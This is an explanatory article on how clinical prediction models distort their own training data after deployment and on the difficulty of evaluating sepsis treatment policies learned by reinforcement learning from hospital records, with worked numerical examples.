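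Better ECMO machines would not change this prediction, because no transplant patient would be connected to one. Selective labels have the same effect in lending, but the lender's log is visibly missing an outcome for each rejected applicant. The transplant patients' recorded deaths, however, appear to confirm the prognosis.

### Retraining on two decades of intensive care

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated the second loop with records from a Boston hospital. The data covered 31,269 intensive-care stays of more than 48 hours between 1996 and 2019, about 10% of which ended in death. The models predicted death from 47 facts about the patient.

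The researchers assumed that clinicians would give only palliative care to patients the model flagged as likely to die. If a flagged patient had in fact survived, the researchers changed that patient's record to a death before retraining. They did not change the records of patients who had died without being flagged, because those patients would have received treatment and died anyway.

With the true outcomes, a model that learned from each new year of data did much better than one trained on data up to 1997 and never updated, but with the altered outcomes it did worse.

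Adam and colleagues measured this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the usual measure of accuracy for a risk score. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can flag far too many people without its AUC falling. In another experiment, a logistic regression began by flagging 20% of the patients who would survive, which is its false positive rate. Over about 50 updates, its AUC on untouched test patients stayed almost the same while its false positive rate kept rising.

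In a simplified example, 100 of 1,000 patients will die whatever happens and 900 will survive if treated. The model flags 180 of the 900, clinicians withhold treatment, and all 180 die. The log now contains only 720 survivors, none of whom the model flagged, so its recorded false positive rate is zero. The engineers want a rate of 20%, so they lower the threshold until the model flags 144 of those 720. If the order of the scores hasn't changed, the model will now flag 324 of every 900 patients who could survive, or 36%. After another round the figure is 49%, while the AUC stays the same throughout.

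Adam and colleagues set the threshold using both the original training data and the new data, which slows this process. They also knew the true outcomes of their test patients. A hospital could not calculate the actual false positive rate from its own log, because the 180 avoidable deaths would appear there as correct predictions. The hospital would need records from before it introduced the model, or from patients whose care the model had not affected.

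The paper suggests watching for a sudden rise in the share of recorded deaths that the model predicted. If the model in the example flagged 60 of the 100 unavoidable deaths, adding the 180 avoidable deaths would raise this share from 60% to 86%. In tests with 1,000 training patients, detecting the loop took 20 new patients when the initial false positive rate was 20%, but 440 when it was 5%. A real improvement in the model could also raise this share, so the test also requires checking how clinicians are using the predictions.

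Clinicians who sometimes ignored the model slowed the damage. Retraining on only the most recent year of data was among the worst options, although earlier research had recommended it for adapting quickly to changes in the hospital. The best simple remedy was to exclude every new patient the model had flagged. This worked almost as well as removing just the altered records, which only the researchers could identify.

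### How thresholds and larger models affect the damage

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues tested which design choices make this loop worse. They used the same hospital database along with data on income and credit risk, and again assumed that every false positive would turn into a recorded event.

Engineers often set the threshold to maximise the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. On the hospital data this gave a false positive rate of 19%. A threshold that gave a rate of 9% had a slightly lower F1 score at first, but the model performed better over later updates. At an initial false positive rate of 20%, a network with four hidden layers declined much more than a logistic regression, because the larger model could fit the false labels more closely. At 10% there was no clear difference. Standard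 techniques for preventing overfitting reduced the decline.

Frequent updates did no measurable extra harm if the engineers kept all the earlier data. If they discarded old records as new ones arrived, frequent updates did more harm, because the altered records soon made up a larger share of the data.

Adam and colleagues also tested several methods for finding mislabelled records. These methods work best when errors are random, but the loop's errors occur in the records where the model already predicts a death. On the credit data, none of the methods found such errors better than chance. A silent trial, in which a hospital runs the model without showing anyone its predictions, cannot reveal the problem either, because unseen predictions cannot change outcomes.

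These experiments show how bad the loop could become if clinicians always followed the model and every wrongly flagged patient died. They don't estimate how often clinicians follow the model or how often wrongly flagged patients die, and by design they exclude warnings that save patients.

### Real alerts in Toronto

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a warning system affected its own data. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used the system, CHARTwatch, since October 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and those who agreed were more likely to act.

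The researchers then simulated retraining with different assumptions about how often an alert saves a patient. The version closest to the real system assumed 10%. AUC changed by less than 2% at any one retraining, but the changes added up over time. This effect is much milder than the worst cases above, although the estimate depends on using charts and surveys to judge what would have happened without the alert.

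To reduce the bias, Colacci and colleagues tried removing patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate, since the alert might have saved them. This may help, but it can overcorrect. Suppose 100 patients receive an alert, 30 of them would deteriorate without help, and the alert saves three. The recorded rate of deterioration is then 27%, close to the true risk of 30%. Removing the 73 patients who did not deteriorate leaves only the 27 who did, which raises the estimated risk for similar patients to 100%. Removing everyone who had an alert would avoid this distortion, but the only high-risk patients left in the new data would be those the model had missed.

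The loop also makes ordinary monitoring hard to interpret. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a readmission score at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In the last year of the study, readmissions may have been falling relative to predictions, which could mean that care had improved or that the score had become less accurate. In February 2021, the same hospital began using a suicide-risk model on a broader population, and the number of patients that staff had to screen to find one true case jumped from 19 to 136. The model appeared to have become much worse, but the figure for the original population was still about 22.

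*Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* reviewed models in use and found that most post-deployment studies did not report the model's accuracy in practice. Of the three that did, one reported an improvement and two reported marked declines. Those declines could reflect failing models or successful treatment, and accuracy figures alone don't show which.

### A harmful model whose accuracy improves

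A model can harm patients before anyone retrains it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of palliative radiotherapy for patients with advanced cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a medical centre decides to give it only to patients with a good chance of surviving for six months. Fast-growing tumours shorten survival, but they also respond better to radiotherapy. The centre therefore withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

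The following numbers are illustrative. The centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and it used to treat everyone.

| | Slow-growing | Fast-growing | Total survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 60 of 100 survive | 40 of 100 survive | 100 of 200 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 of 100 survive | 20 of 100 survive | 80 of 200 | 0.71 |

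The model, trained on the old records, predicts 60% survival for patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% for those with fast-growing ones. The centre gives radiotherapy to anyone whose predicted survival is above 50%, so only patients with slow-growing tumours receive it. In this example, radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours but doubles survival for fast-growing ones. Survival in the fast-growing group therefore falls from 40% to 20%, and 20 more patients die. The gap between the groups widens from 20 percentage points to 40, which makes survival easier to predict, so a centre that judged the model by its AUC would conclude that the rollout had gone well.

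Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that patients fall into two groups, that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, that it now treats only one group, and that the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment never reduces survival and the hospital gives it only to patients with a good prognosis, the AUC stays the same or rises. The new policy is harmful if everyone used to receive the treatment, because the group with the poor prognosis loses it, and beneficial if no one did, because the group with the good prognosis gains it. In both cases, the gap in survival between the groups widens.

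Under the same assumptions, a change in AUC has a clear meaning only for someone who knows the earlier policy:

| Who receives treatment now | Who received it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
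| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The last row describes an early-warning system that introduces a new treatment. If the treatment works, high-risk patients' outcomes become more like those of other patients, and the AUC falls. A hospital that withdrew the system because its AUC fell would be removing something that helped patients.

In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. The table is a poor substitute for a trial because doctors rarely treat everyone or no one, most scores use far more than two groups, and AUC can change when the patients change. The researchers recommend the table only for checking a model that a hospital has already introduced without a proper evaluation.

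### Why perfect calibration is a bad sign

A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that 40% of patients given a 40% chance of survival survive. In the radiotherapy example, the model was calibrated before deployment but not afterwards, when it predicted a 40% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them survived. A calibration check would have shown that something had changed.

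Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then for every kind of patient, either the treatment stayed the same or changing it had no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. The proof is that if each group's outcomes match the same predictions before and after deployment, the outcomes haven't changed.

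This conclusion applies only to the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose the centre had instead given radiotherapy only to patients with fast-growing tumours. The number of survivors would have stayed at 100 and the model would have remained calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided unnecessary side effects.

Retraining the harmful model would also remove the only warning sign. The new version would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the centre would keep withholding treatment from them. The model's predictions would be calibrated and its AUC would still be 0.71. It would look correct in every new log, even though 20 more of every 200 patients would die than under the old policy.

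### Predicting the outcome under a stated treatment

The radiotherapy model predicts how long patients survive under whatever care they usually receive. The centre needed to know how survival would differ with and without radiotherapy. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend prediction under intervention, which estimates a patient's outcome under a specified treatment. For a patient with a fast-growing tumour, it would estimate survival at 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without. For an asthmatic patient with pneumonia, it would estimate the risk if the patient were sent home.

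Ideally, such a model would learn from randomised trials. With ordinary records, developers can use importance weighting or other causal inference methods, but hidden confounders are likely because doctors often respond to how ill a patient looks.

The method also needs overlap, meaning that similar patients in the data must have received different treatments. If a hospital has withheld ECMO from every transplant patient for five years, engineers cannot learn from its recent records how such patients would do with it. They would have to use older data, data from other hospitals or a trial. Even so, stating the treatment helps immediately, because a prediction labelled "survival without ECMO" would not look like a reason to withhold ECMO. Choosing among many possible treatments over a patient's whole stay is a harder problem.

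### Randomising wards instead of patients

A randomised trial can show whether using a model helps patients without anyone having to predict each patient's counterfactual outcome. Van Amsterdam et al. and Balcarcel et al. both favour cluster-randomised trials, in which some wards, hospitals or clinical teams get the model and others do not. Researchers then compare patients' outcomes directly, regardless of how the model's AUC changes.

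Randomising individual patients would be simpler, but clinicians could learn from the alerts and change how they treat all their patients. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* checked for this in a trial of alerts about medicines given to patients with kidney injury. The alerts' effect did not weaken significantly as hospitals used them for longer or as clinicians saw more of them. These results are reassuring, although the checks could miss a small carry-over to patients without alerts.

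The same trial shows how misleading a comparison with earlier patients can be. In the control group, which received no alerts, 26.8% of patients had one of the bad outcomes the trial measured, compared with 16.8% of similar patients before the trial. The researchers suspect that patients were sicker because the trial took place during the COVID pandemic. Without a control group, the researchers could have blamed the alerts for a rise of ten percentage points.

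Randomising whole wards takes more patients, because people on the same ward share staff and habits. If m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between wards, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 20 wards of 200 patients each and a ρ of just 0.01, the factor is about 3, so 4,000 patients provide as much information as about 1,300 randomised individually. Balcarcel and colleagues add that a trial can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date. The result also applies only to the version tested, and the first retraining produces a different one. During the trial, however, engineers can retrain the model on outcomes it has not influenced, taken from the wards that don't use it.

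### The cost of keeping some patients unscored

A hospital could keep collecting records unaffected by the model's scores by maintaining a permanent holdout of patients for whom it never calculates one. Engineers would retrain the model on these records alone or use them to correct the rest of the log. Such a holdout is ethically difficult because a useful score would have helped some of these patients.

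Suppose a hospital has 50,000 patients a year, 4% of them would deteriorate without a score, and the score prevents one in ten of these cases. A 10% holdout contains 5,000 patients, of whom 200 deteriorate. The score would have prevented 20 of those cases. If it prevented half of all cases instead, it would have prevented 100 of the 200. A holdout therefore harms the most patients when the score works well, which is also when the rest of the log is most distorted. For a system with effects as small as those estimated for CHARTwatch, the distortion may be too small to justify a holdout.

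Withholding the score from a random half of patients is easier to justify when nobody knows whether it helps, since those patients may be no worse off without it. Some could even be better off. In the ECMO example, a transplant patient in the holdout might receive treatment that they would have been denied because of the score.

Adam and colleagues argued in 2020 that clinics would not accept randomised decisions, because clinicians would lose trust in a model that treated two similar patients differently. Withholding the score from a whole ward would partly avoid this problem, since its staff would see no scores to compare. In their 2022 paper, they suggested that clinicians instead record their own judgement of a random sample of patients before and after seeing the prediction. Nobody loses access to the score, and the hospital learns how much it influences decisions. But this method only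 records clinicians' opinions of the patients, not what would have happened to those patients without the score.

### How Scotland handled its old score

Scotland's national risk score, SPARRA, shows what can happen without a holdout. It predicts a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. It has been in use since 2006, and the public health service calculates it every month for almost the whole population. General practitioners (GPs) can look up the scores and offer extra care to people at high risk.

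Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, describe the fourth version of SPARRA, which they trained on records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018. GPs could see the third version's scores during those years. The scores were so widely available that the researchers could not observe what would have happened without them.

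Suppose the third version predicts a 30% risk for a patient, and the GP's extra care reduces the risk to 15%. The fourth version, trained on the results, predicts 15%. If it replaced the third version, the GP might stop the extra care and the risk would return to 30%. Liley and colleagues proposed giving GPs the higher of the two scores, here 30%. This slightly worsens AUC and calibration but avoids the underestimate.

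The fourth version had an AUC of 0.799, compared with 0.781 for the third. The 50,000 people it ranked as most at risk included about 4,000 more who had an emergency admission or died than the third version's top 50,000. It was also better calibrated for people the two versions scored very differently. This calibration comparison may overstate the new version's advantage, because GPs who saw the third version's scores could have helped some of the patients whose risk it appeared to overestimate.

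Taking the higher score is cautious when a high score brings extra care. It would be harmful in the ECMO example, where a high predicted risk of death leads to less treatment. It would also become harder to defend with each new version, because if medicine made a condition less dangerous, the oldest version would still keep those patients' scores high. Their GPs would then spend time on them that other patients needed more.

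### Few updates, and rules that focus on accuracy

Hospitals rarely update their models. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 prediction models that had reached clinical use, in articles published between 2010 and the start of 2024. Only seven (13%) had been updated. Four updates recalibrated the predictions and two removed some inputs, while the article on the seventh did not explain the method. SPARRA's third version also ran without refitting from 2013 to 2023. The review found no pragmatic randomised trials, which test a tool under everyday conditions, and it may have missed unpublished updates.

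The retraining loops are therefore mostly a risk for the future, whereas a self-fulfilling prediction needs no retraining to do harm.

Regulators have begun to prepare for models that change after approval. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe guiding principles from the US Food and Drug Administration that let a company specify certain future updates in its initial application, so that it does not need a new approval for each one. The principles also call for monitoring after release, and the European Medicines Agency recommends planned monitoring. In both cases, according to the researchers, the monitoring focuses on predictive performance. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addresses feedback loops directly by requiring developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

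A rule that allowed an update whenever AUC held steady would approve the radiotherapy model and could reject an early-warning system that saved lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues want hospitals to monitor changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes instead. Balcarcel and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, a widely used reporting guideline for prediction models, does not require researchers to explain how treatment prompted by a model might affect the model's later performance.

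## Sepsis treatment policies learned from doctors' records

A hospital risk score predicts what will happen to a patient and leaves treatment to doctors, whereas a treatment policy recommends a dose every few hours. Researchers have built many of these policies for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The policies mostly learn from the outcomes of doctors' past decisions and not yet from the outcomes of their own recommendations.

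The same credit problem would arise once hospitals used these policies. Doctors would accept some recommendations and override others, often for reasons that aren't recorded. Suppose they followed the system's advice except when a patient looked worse than the chart suggested. Patients would then do better when doctors followed the advice, even if the advice made no difference, and the next version would learn to repeat it.

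### The AI Clinician

The best-known of these systems is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Doctors vary widely in how much of each they give. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) explains the design in more detail.

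The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 states by their measurements, and every four hours it chooses one of 25 combinations of the two treatments. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a grid of this kind, with five levels for each treatment. The first level is no treatment, and the other four each cover a quarter of the doses that doctors gave. The AI Clinician's reward depends on whether the patient is alive after 90 days.

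The records show how often patients moved from one state to another after each dose. The system uses these frequencies to work backwards from survival or death and assign each dose a value. Suppose 100 patients in one state received a medium dose, and 60 of them then reached a state with 90% survival while 40 reached a state with 50%. The medium dose is worth 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%. If a low dose in the same state is worth 70%, the system credits the medium dose with the difference and recommends it. The system could recommend only doses that doctors had chosen fairly often in that state.

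On average, the resulting policy gave more vasopressors and less fluid than doctors did. According to *OVISS*, an appraisal of a later sepsis study published on the critical-care website The Bottom Line, the 2018 paper concluded that the system's treatments were on average better than the doctors'.

### Sicker patients get more drugs

This calculation does not distinguish between patients in the same state, but doctors treat the ones who look sicker more aggressively. Heavy doses therefore often precede deaths that they did not cause. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for a treatment (its indication) also affects the outcome.

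Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients are severely ill. Doctors give a vasopressor to 90% of these patients and to 10% of the others. The drug cuts deaths from 60% to 40% among the severely ill and from 10% to 8% among the others. Of the 500 treated patients, 184 die (36.8%), compared with 75 of the 500 untreated patients (15%). A system with no record of severity would estimate that the drug more than doubles the risk of death.

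Sorting patients into states is supposed to prevent this, but the learned policy can change with the sorting's random starting point. Gottesman and colleagues divided the measurements of 19,275 sepsis patients into 100 groups and learned a policy from them. When they repeated the grouping from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of recommendations. With 200 groups, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%.

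Missing information can also make a drug look better than it is. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, trained a policy that consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors had given them to only about 40% of such patients, and much less often in the last ten hours. The researchers point out that families often decide, after talking to the doctor, to stop extraordinary treatment, and that these decisions were missing from the training data. The doctor then withholds the drug and the patient dies, so withholding it appears to cause the death. Several other learning methods gave similar recommendations, but they all used the same incomplete records.

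### Importance weights over many steps

Without a model of how patients respond, importance weighting can still estimate how well a new policy would perform. The weight for a support ticket depended on one choice, but a stay in intensive care involves many, so the weight has to account for the whole sequence of choices.

The probability of a complete record under the doctors' policy is

(starting state) × (first dose) × (patient's response) × (second dose) × (patient's response) × …,

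where each bracket stands for a probability given everything before it. Under a new policy, only the probabilities of the doses change, because a patient's body responds to a dose in the same way whoever chose it. If we divide the new product by the old one, the other terms cancel and leave the weight

w = (π₁/β₁) × (π₂/β₂) × … × (π_T/β_T).

Here π₁ is the probability that the new policy would choose the first recorded dose, β₁ is the probability that doctors would, and T is the number of steps. The formula assumes no hidden confounders.

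A fixed policy always recommends the same dose in the same state, so each π is 1 if the doctor gave that dose and 0 otherwise. A single disagreement makes the whole record's weight zero. If the policy agrees with doctors half the time at each of ten steps, only one record in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 matches it throughout. About ten of every 10,000 patients remain, and one more death among them raises the estimated death rate by ten percentage points. With 20 steps, only about one record in a million matches.

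Sepsis is particularly difficult because the reward comes only at the end. When a policy aims to control blood sugar, by contrast, each reading can provide a reward, so an analyst can learn something from a record that matches the policy for only a few steps.

### Three admissions' worth of evidence

Effective sample size measures how much information remains after weighting. The usual formula is

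(sum of w)² / (sum of w²).

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of records. If one of ten records has a weight of 100 and the other nine have a weight of 1, it is 109² / 10,009, or about 1.2. The estimate then depends almost entirely on one patient.

Gottesman and colleagues used a simpler count, the number of patients with a weight above zero. Of the 3,855 patients in their test data, an average of 25 received treatment that matched the learned policy throughout. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched the treatment of only 167.

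*Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* (Lee, Chung and colleagues, 2024) had an even smaller effective sample size. Dexmedetomidine is a sedative that may help prevent delirium, a state of acute confusion common in intensive care. The researchers gave the policy's recommended dose a probability of 99% and divided the other 1% among the remaining doses, so that a disagreement with the doctor's dose would not reduce a record's weight to zero. The effective sample size was still only 3.33 out of 2,531 intensive-care admissions, and 8 out of 274 at a second hospital.

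They also used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the total future reward from each state and dose. The two methods gave very different results. Higher scores are better, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Data and method | Learned policy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Main hospital, fitted Q-evaluation | 0.39 (0.36 to 0.42) | −0.05 (−0.08 to −0.03) |
| Main hospital, importance weighting | −0.48 (−3.20 to 1.22) | 0.28 (0.25 to 0.31) |
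| Second hospital, fitted Q-evaluation | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.24) | −0.44 (−0.47 to −0.40) |
| Second hospital, importance weighting | 0.92 (0.01 to 2.67) | −0.25 (−0.36 to −0.14) |

At the main hospital, importance weighting gave the doctors a better estimate than the learned policy, but the policy's interval is too wide to show which was actually better. At the second hospital, the interval extends to 2.67, even though a patient who never became delirious scored only 1.

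The narrow intervals from fitted Q-evaluation are not much more reassuring, because they don't account for possible model errors on doses that doctors rarely gave. Across five test sets from the main hospital, the method's estimates for the doctors ranged from −0.57 to 0.44, while those from importance weighting stayed between 0.27 and 0.29. Lee, Chung and colleagues conclude that the effective samples are too small to judge their policy with reasonable certainty.

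The more recent *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty. The researchers used fitted Q-evaluation to compare a learned policy for steroids with doctors' choices, and estimated an average reward of 1.94 for the policy and 1.84 for the doctors. Each patient contributed 1 for surviving or −1 for dying, plus at most 0.15 a day for up to seven days, and 38.6% of the patients died. If the reward counted all those deaths, the doctors' true average could not be above about 1.3. The estimate for the doctors would then be at least 0.5 too high, which is several times the learned policy's 0.10 advantage. The researchers call for prospective trials.

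### How a policy of never treating anyone can win

Gottesman and colleagues also scored a policy that gave no fluids or vasopressors to anyone. In one comparison, it appeared to beat both the doctors and the learned policy. They used a self-normalised estimate, which medical researchers call weighted importance sampling.

Suppose half of 1,000 patients are mildly ill, and 20% of these get no drugs at any step. That leaves 100 matching records, each with a weight of 5. Only one severely ill patient in 10,000 goes without drugs throughout, so the log probably contains no such patient. If 5% of the mildly ill and 80% of the severely ill would die without treatment, the self-normalised estimate of the death rate is 5%, but the true rate is 42.5%. The weights add up to 500 instead of 1,000, a sign that half the patients are missing, but dividing by the total weight removes this shortfall from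 the estimate.

The learning algorithm can make a similar mistake. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm had little or no data on how such patients fared with minimal treatment, so it estimated that minimal treatment might be better.

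Adding a model of patients fills such gaps with guesses that may be too optimistic. In the same study, survival was worth 100 points and death −100, and each four-hour step reduced the value of the final result by 5%. Stays averaged 13 steps, so a policy under which everyone survived should score about 50. The model estimated about 70, as if every patient survived and left intensive care in about half the usual time. The doubly robust estimate, which used this model, favoured the learned policy, but the self-normalised estimate showed no advantage.

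Some researchers use a simpler check, plotting deaths against the difference between the recommended dose and the dose the patient received, but it was no better. The curve is often U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the two doses agree, which seems to support the policy. Gottesman and colleagues found the same shape for random recommendations and for never treating anyone. Sicker patients receive large doses, so patients whose doses are far from almost any modest recommendation die more often.

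### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Gottesman and colleagues, who included Komorowski and two of his co-authors, warned about the method in general before the AI Clinician paper appeared. In early 2019, Jeter and colleagues criticized the AI Clinician more directly. They tried to reproduce it and found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate for this policy includes only patients who received no drugs, and that these patients are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician did not benefit from the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors do. If the bias had been strong, they said, the system would mostly have recommended no treatment.

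This is good evidence that the AI Clinician did not simply learn to withhold drugs, but it doesn't show that the patients whose treatment matched its recommendations were typical. In the study by Gottesman and colleagues, the 25 matching patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients.

The reply also points out that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' decisions matched the recommended dose. That may be enough to estimate what happens after one such dose. But if doctors chose the recommended dose 5% of the time at each of five steps, only one record in 3.2 million would match all five.

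To show that their model of patients was accurate, Komorowski and colleagues used it to simulate 2.5 million stays under the doctors' policy. The model predicted that 22.47% of patients would die, close to the true figure of 22.5%. A confounded model can also pass this test. The system with no record of severity would correctly predict that 259 of the 1,000 patients die under the doctors' policy, but would still be wrong about whether the drug helps.

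Some of the other criticisms were weaker. Jeter and colleagues used 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so their data could not show when to start either treatment. They also wanted the system to aim for a healthy blood pressure in the short term. Komorowski and colleagues replied that randomised trials had found no difference in deaths between blood-pressure targets, and that improving short-term measurements can make long-term survival worse. They also agreed that evaluation from old records is very difficult, and said the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

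### Staying close to what doctors do

One remedy is to learn only small changes to existing practice. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) did this for drugs that remove excess fluid from the body. Its policy makes one yes-or-no decision a day. In 36 of the 60 patient states, the choice seemed to make little difference to survival, so the policy leaves it to the doctor. In 22 others, it recommends what most doctors already do.

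The effective sample size was 3,168 out of 6,805 hospital stays. When the researchers removed the option of deferring to doctors, every policy they trained had an effective sample below 10% of the validation data. They estimated that the final policy would reduce deaths from 6.2% to 5.7%, but the 95% interval for the reduction just included zero.

A large effective sample does not remove hidden confounding. In the two states where the policy disagreed with most doctors, it always recommended the drug, while doctors gave it about a third of the time. Patients in these states tended to have mild kidney impairment, which could explain the doctors' caution. The doctors may also have known which of these patients could tolerate the drug. If so, those who received it would have done better partly because of how doctors chose them.

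### How far a hidden factor could change the result

No test on the records can prove that they contain every confounder, but an analyst can calculate how much a hidden one of a given strength could bias the results. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, express that strength as a number, Γ (gamma). If two patients have identical records but differ in some hidden way, the odds that a doctor chooses one treatment over another can differ between them by a factor of at most Γ. If Γ is 1, the hidden difference has no influence on treatment.

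Even a moderate influence can be disastrous if it affects every decision. Suppose half of all patients will survive and half will die, whatever the treatment. Doctors can partly tell which is which, and at each step they treat two-thirds of the future survivors and one-third of the others. The odds are 2 to 1 and 1 to 2, so Γ is 4. An analyst who doesn't know what the doctors noticed would get these estimates, even with unlimited data:

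| Number of decisions | Estimated survival if always treated | Estimated survival if never treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The true figure is 50% throughout. Each decision reveals a little more about the hidden difference, and the analyst credits all of it to the treatment.

Namkoong and colleagues therefore concentrate on cases in which a hidden factor affects only one decision. Their example is whether to give antibiotics when a patient arrives, which may depend on things an emergency doctor knows or suspects but nobody records. They assume that later decisions follow standard rules based on recorded measurements. For a chosen Γ, their method finds each policy's worst and best results consistent with the data. The analyst can then raise Γ until the ranges for two policies overlap.

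They tested the method on a simulation of sepsis with up to five decisions and a true Γ of 5, which means doctors gave antibiotics to about 69% of patients with good hidden prospects and 31% of the others. The method could show that immediate antibiotics were better for any Γ up to 5.6. A cruder method, which multiplies or divides each weight by Γ, could show this only up to 1.75. In a second simulation, about speech therapy for autistic children, an ordinary estimate made the worse of two policies look better. The new bounds showed that hidden confounding could explain the apparent advantage.

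Clinicians still have to judge what value of Γ is realistic. Assuming only one confounded decision is more plausible for the first antibiotics than for vasopressors, which doctors adjust for hours while watching the patient. The method also needs overlap, and Namkoong and colleagues found that estimation became difficult beyond about ten steps.

### When to start vasopressin

Patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure is dangerously low, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first. Doctors may then add a second drug, vasopressin, but guidelines contain little advice on when to start it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. Their study, known as OVISS, trained the policy on 3,608 patients from California and tested it on others, including 10,217 from 227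 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

In those outside hospitals, the policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, compared with the 31% who received it. It would also have started vasopressin while patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine (a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37). When doctors acted as the policy recommended, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower after adjustment for recorded differences (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

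The researchers reported an E-value of 1.46 for this result. An E-value is the minimum strength that a hidden factor would need to explain away an association entirely. Suppose the factor is at most E times as common in one group as in the other, and multiplies the risk of death by at most E. It can then distort the ratio of the two groups' risks by a factor of at most

E² / (2E − 1).

Setting this equal to the observed risk ratio R, or to 1/R if R is below 1, gives the smallest E that would be enough. For an R above 1, the solution is

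E = R + √(R × (R − 1)).

Because many of the patients died, the odds ratio exaggerates the difference in risk. Taking its square root, a common approximation, gives a risk ratio of 0.90. The inverse is 1.11, and putting that into the formula shows that a hidden factor would need a strength of 1.46 to account for the whole estimate. It would need a strength of only about 1.27 to move the upper end of the interval from 0.91 to 1.

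Suppose vasopressin timing made no difference, but doctors took longer to control the source of infection (for example, by draining an abscess) in some patients. If this delay affected everyone whose treatment went against the policy and 68% of those whose treatment followed it, the delay would have to raise the risk of death by 46% to produce the OVISS result. If it affected 60% and 41% of these groups, respectively, it would have to raise the risk by about 77%.

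The source of infection, or how long doctors took to control it, could plausibly be such a factor, and the data included neither. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, add antibiotics and bacterial culture results to the missing information, and say that relatively small unrecorded differences could affect the result. The E-value also summarises confounding as if there were a single treatment decision. Doctors decided about vasopressin every hour, so a weaker influence on each decision could have accumulated.

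Kalimouttou and colleagues ran other checks for confounding. One tested whether following the policy appeared to affect deaths differently in odd-numbered and even-numbered hours, which it shouldn't. The Bottom Line reports that these checks produced no false positives. But late control of an infection would raise deaths in odd and even hours alike, so the odd-even check could not detect confounding from it.

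The policy may also have recommended vasopressin so often because it had only one decision to make. When Gottesman and colleagues trained a system that could only decide whether to put a patient on a breathing tube, it chose the tube noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care and had no other way to provide it. The excess disappeared when they let the system give fluids and vasopressors as well.

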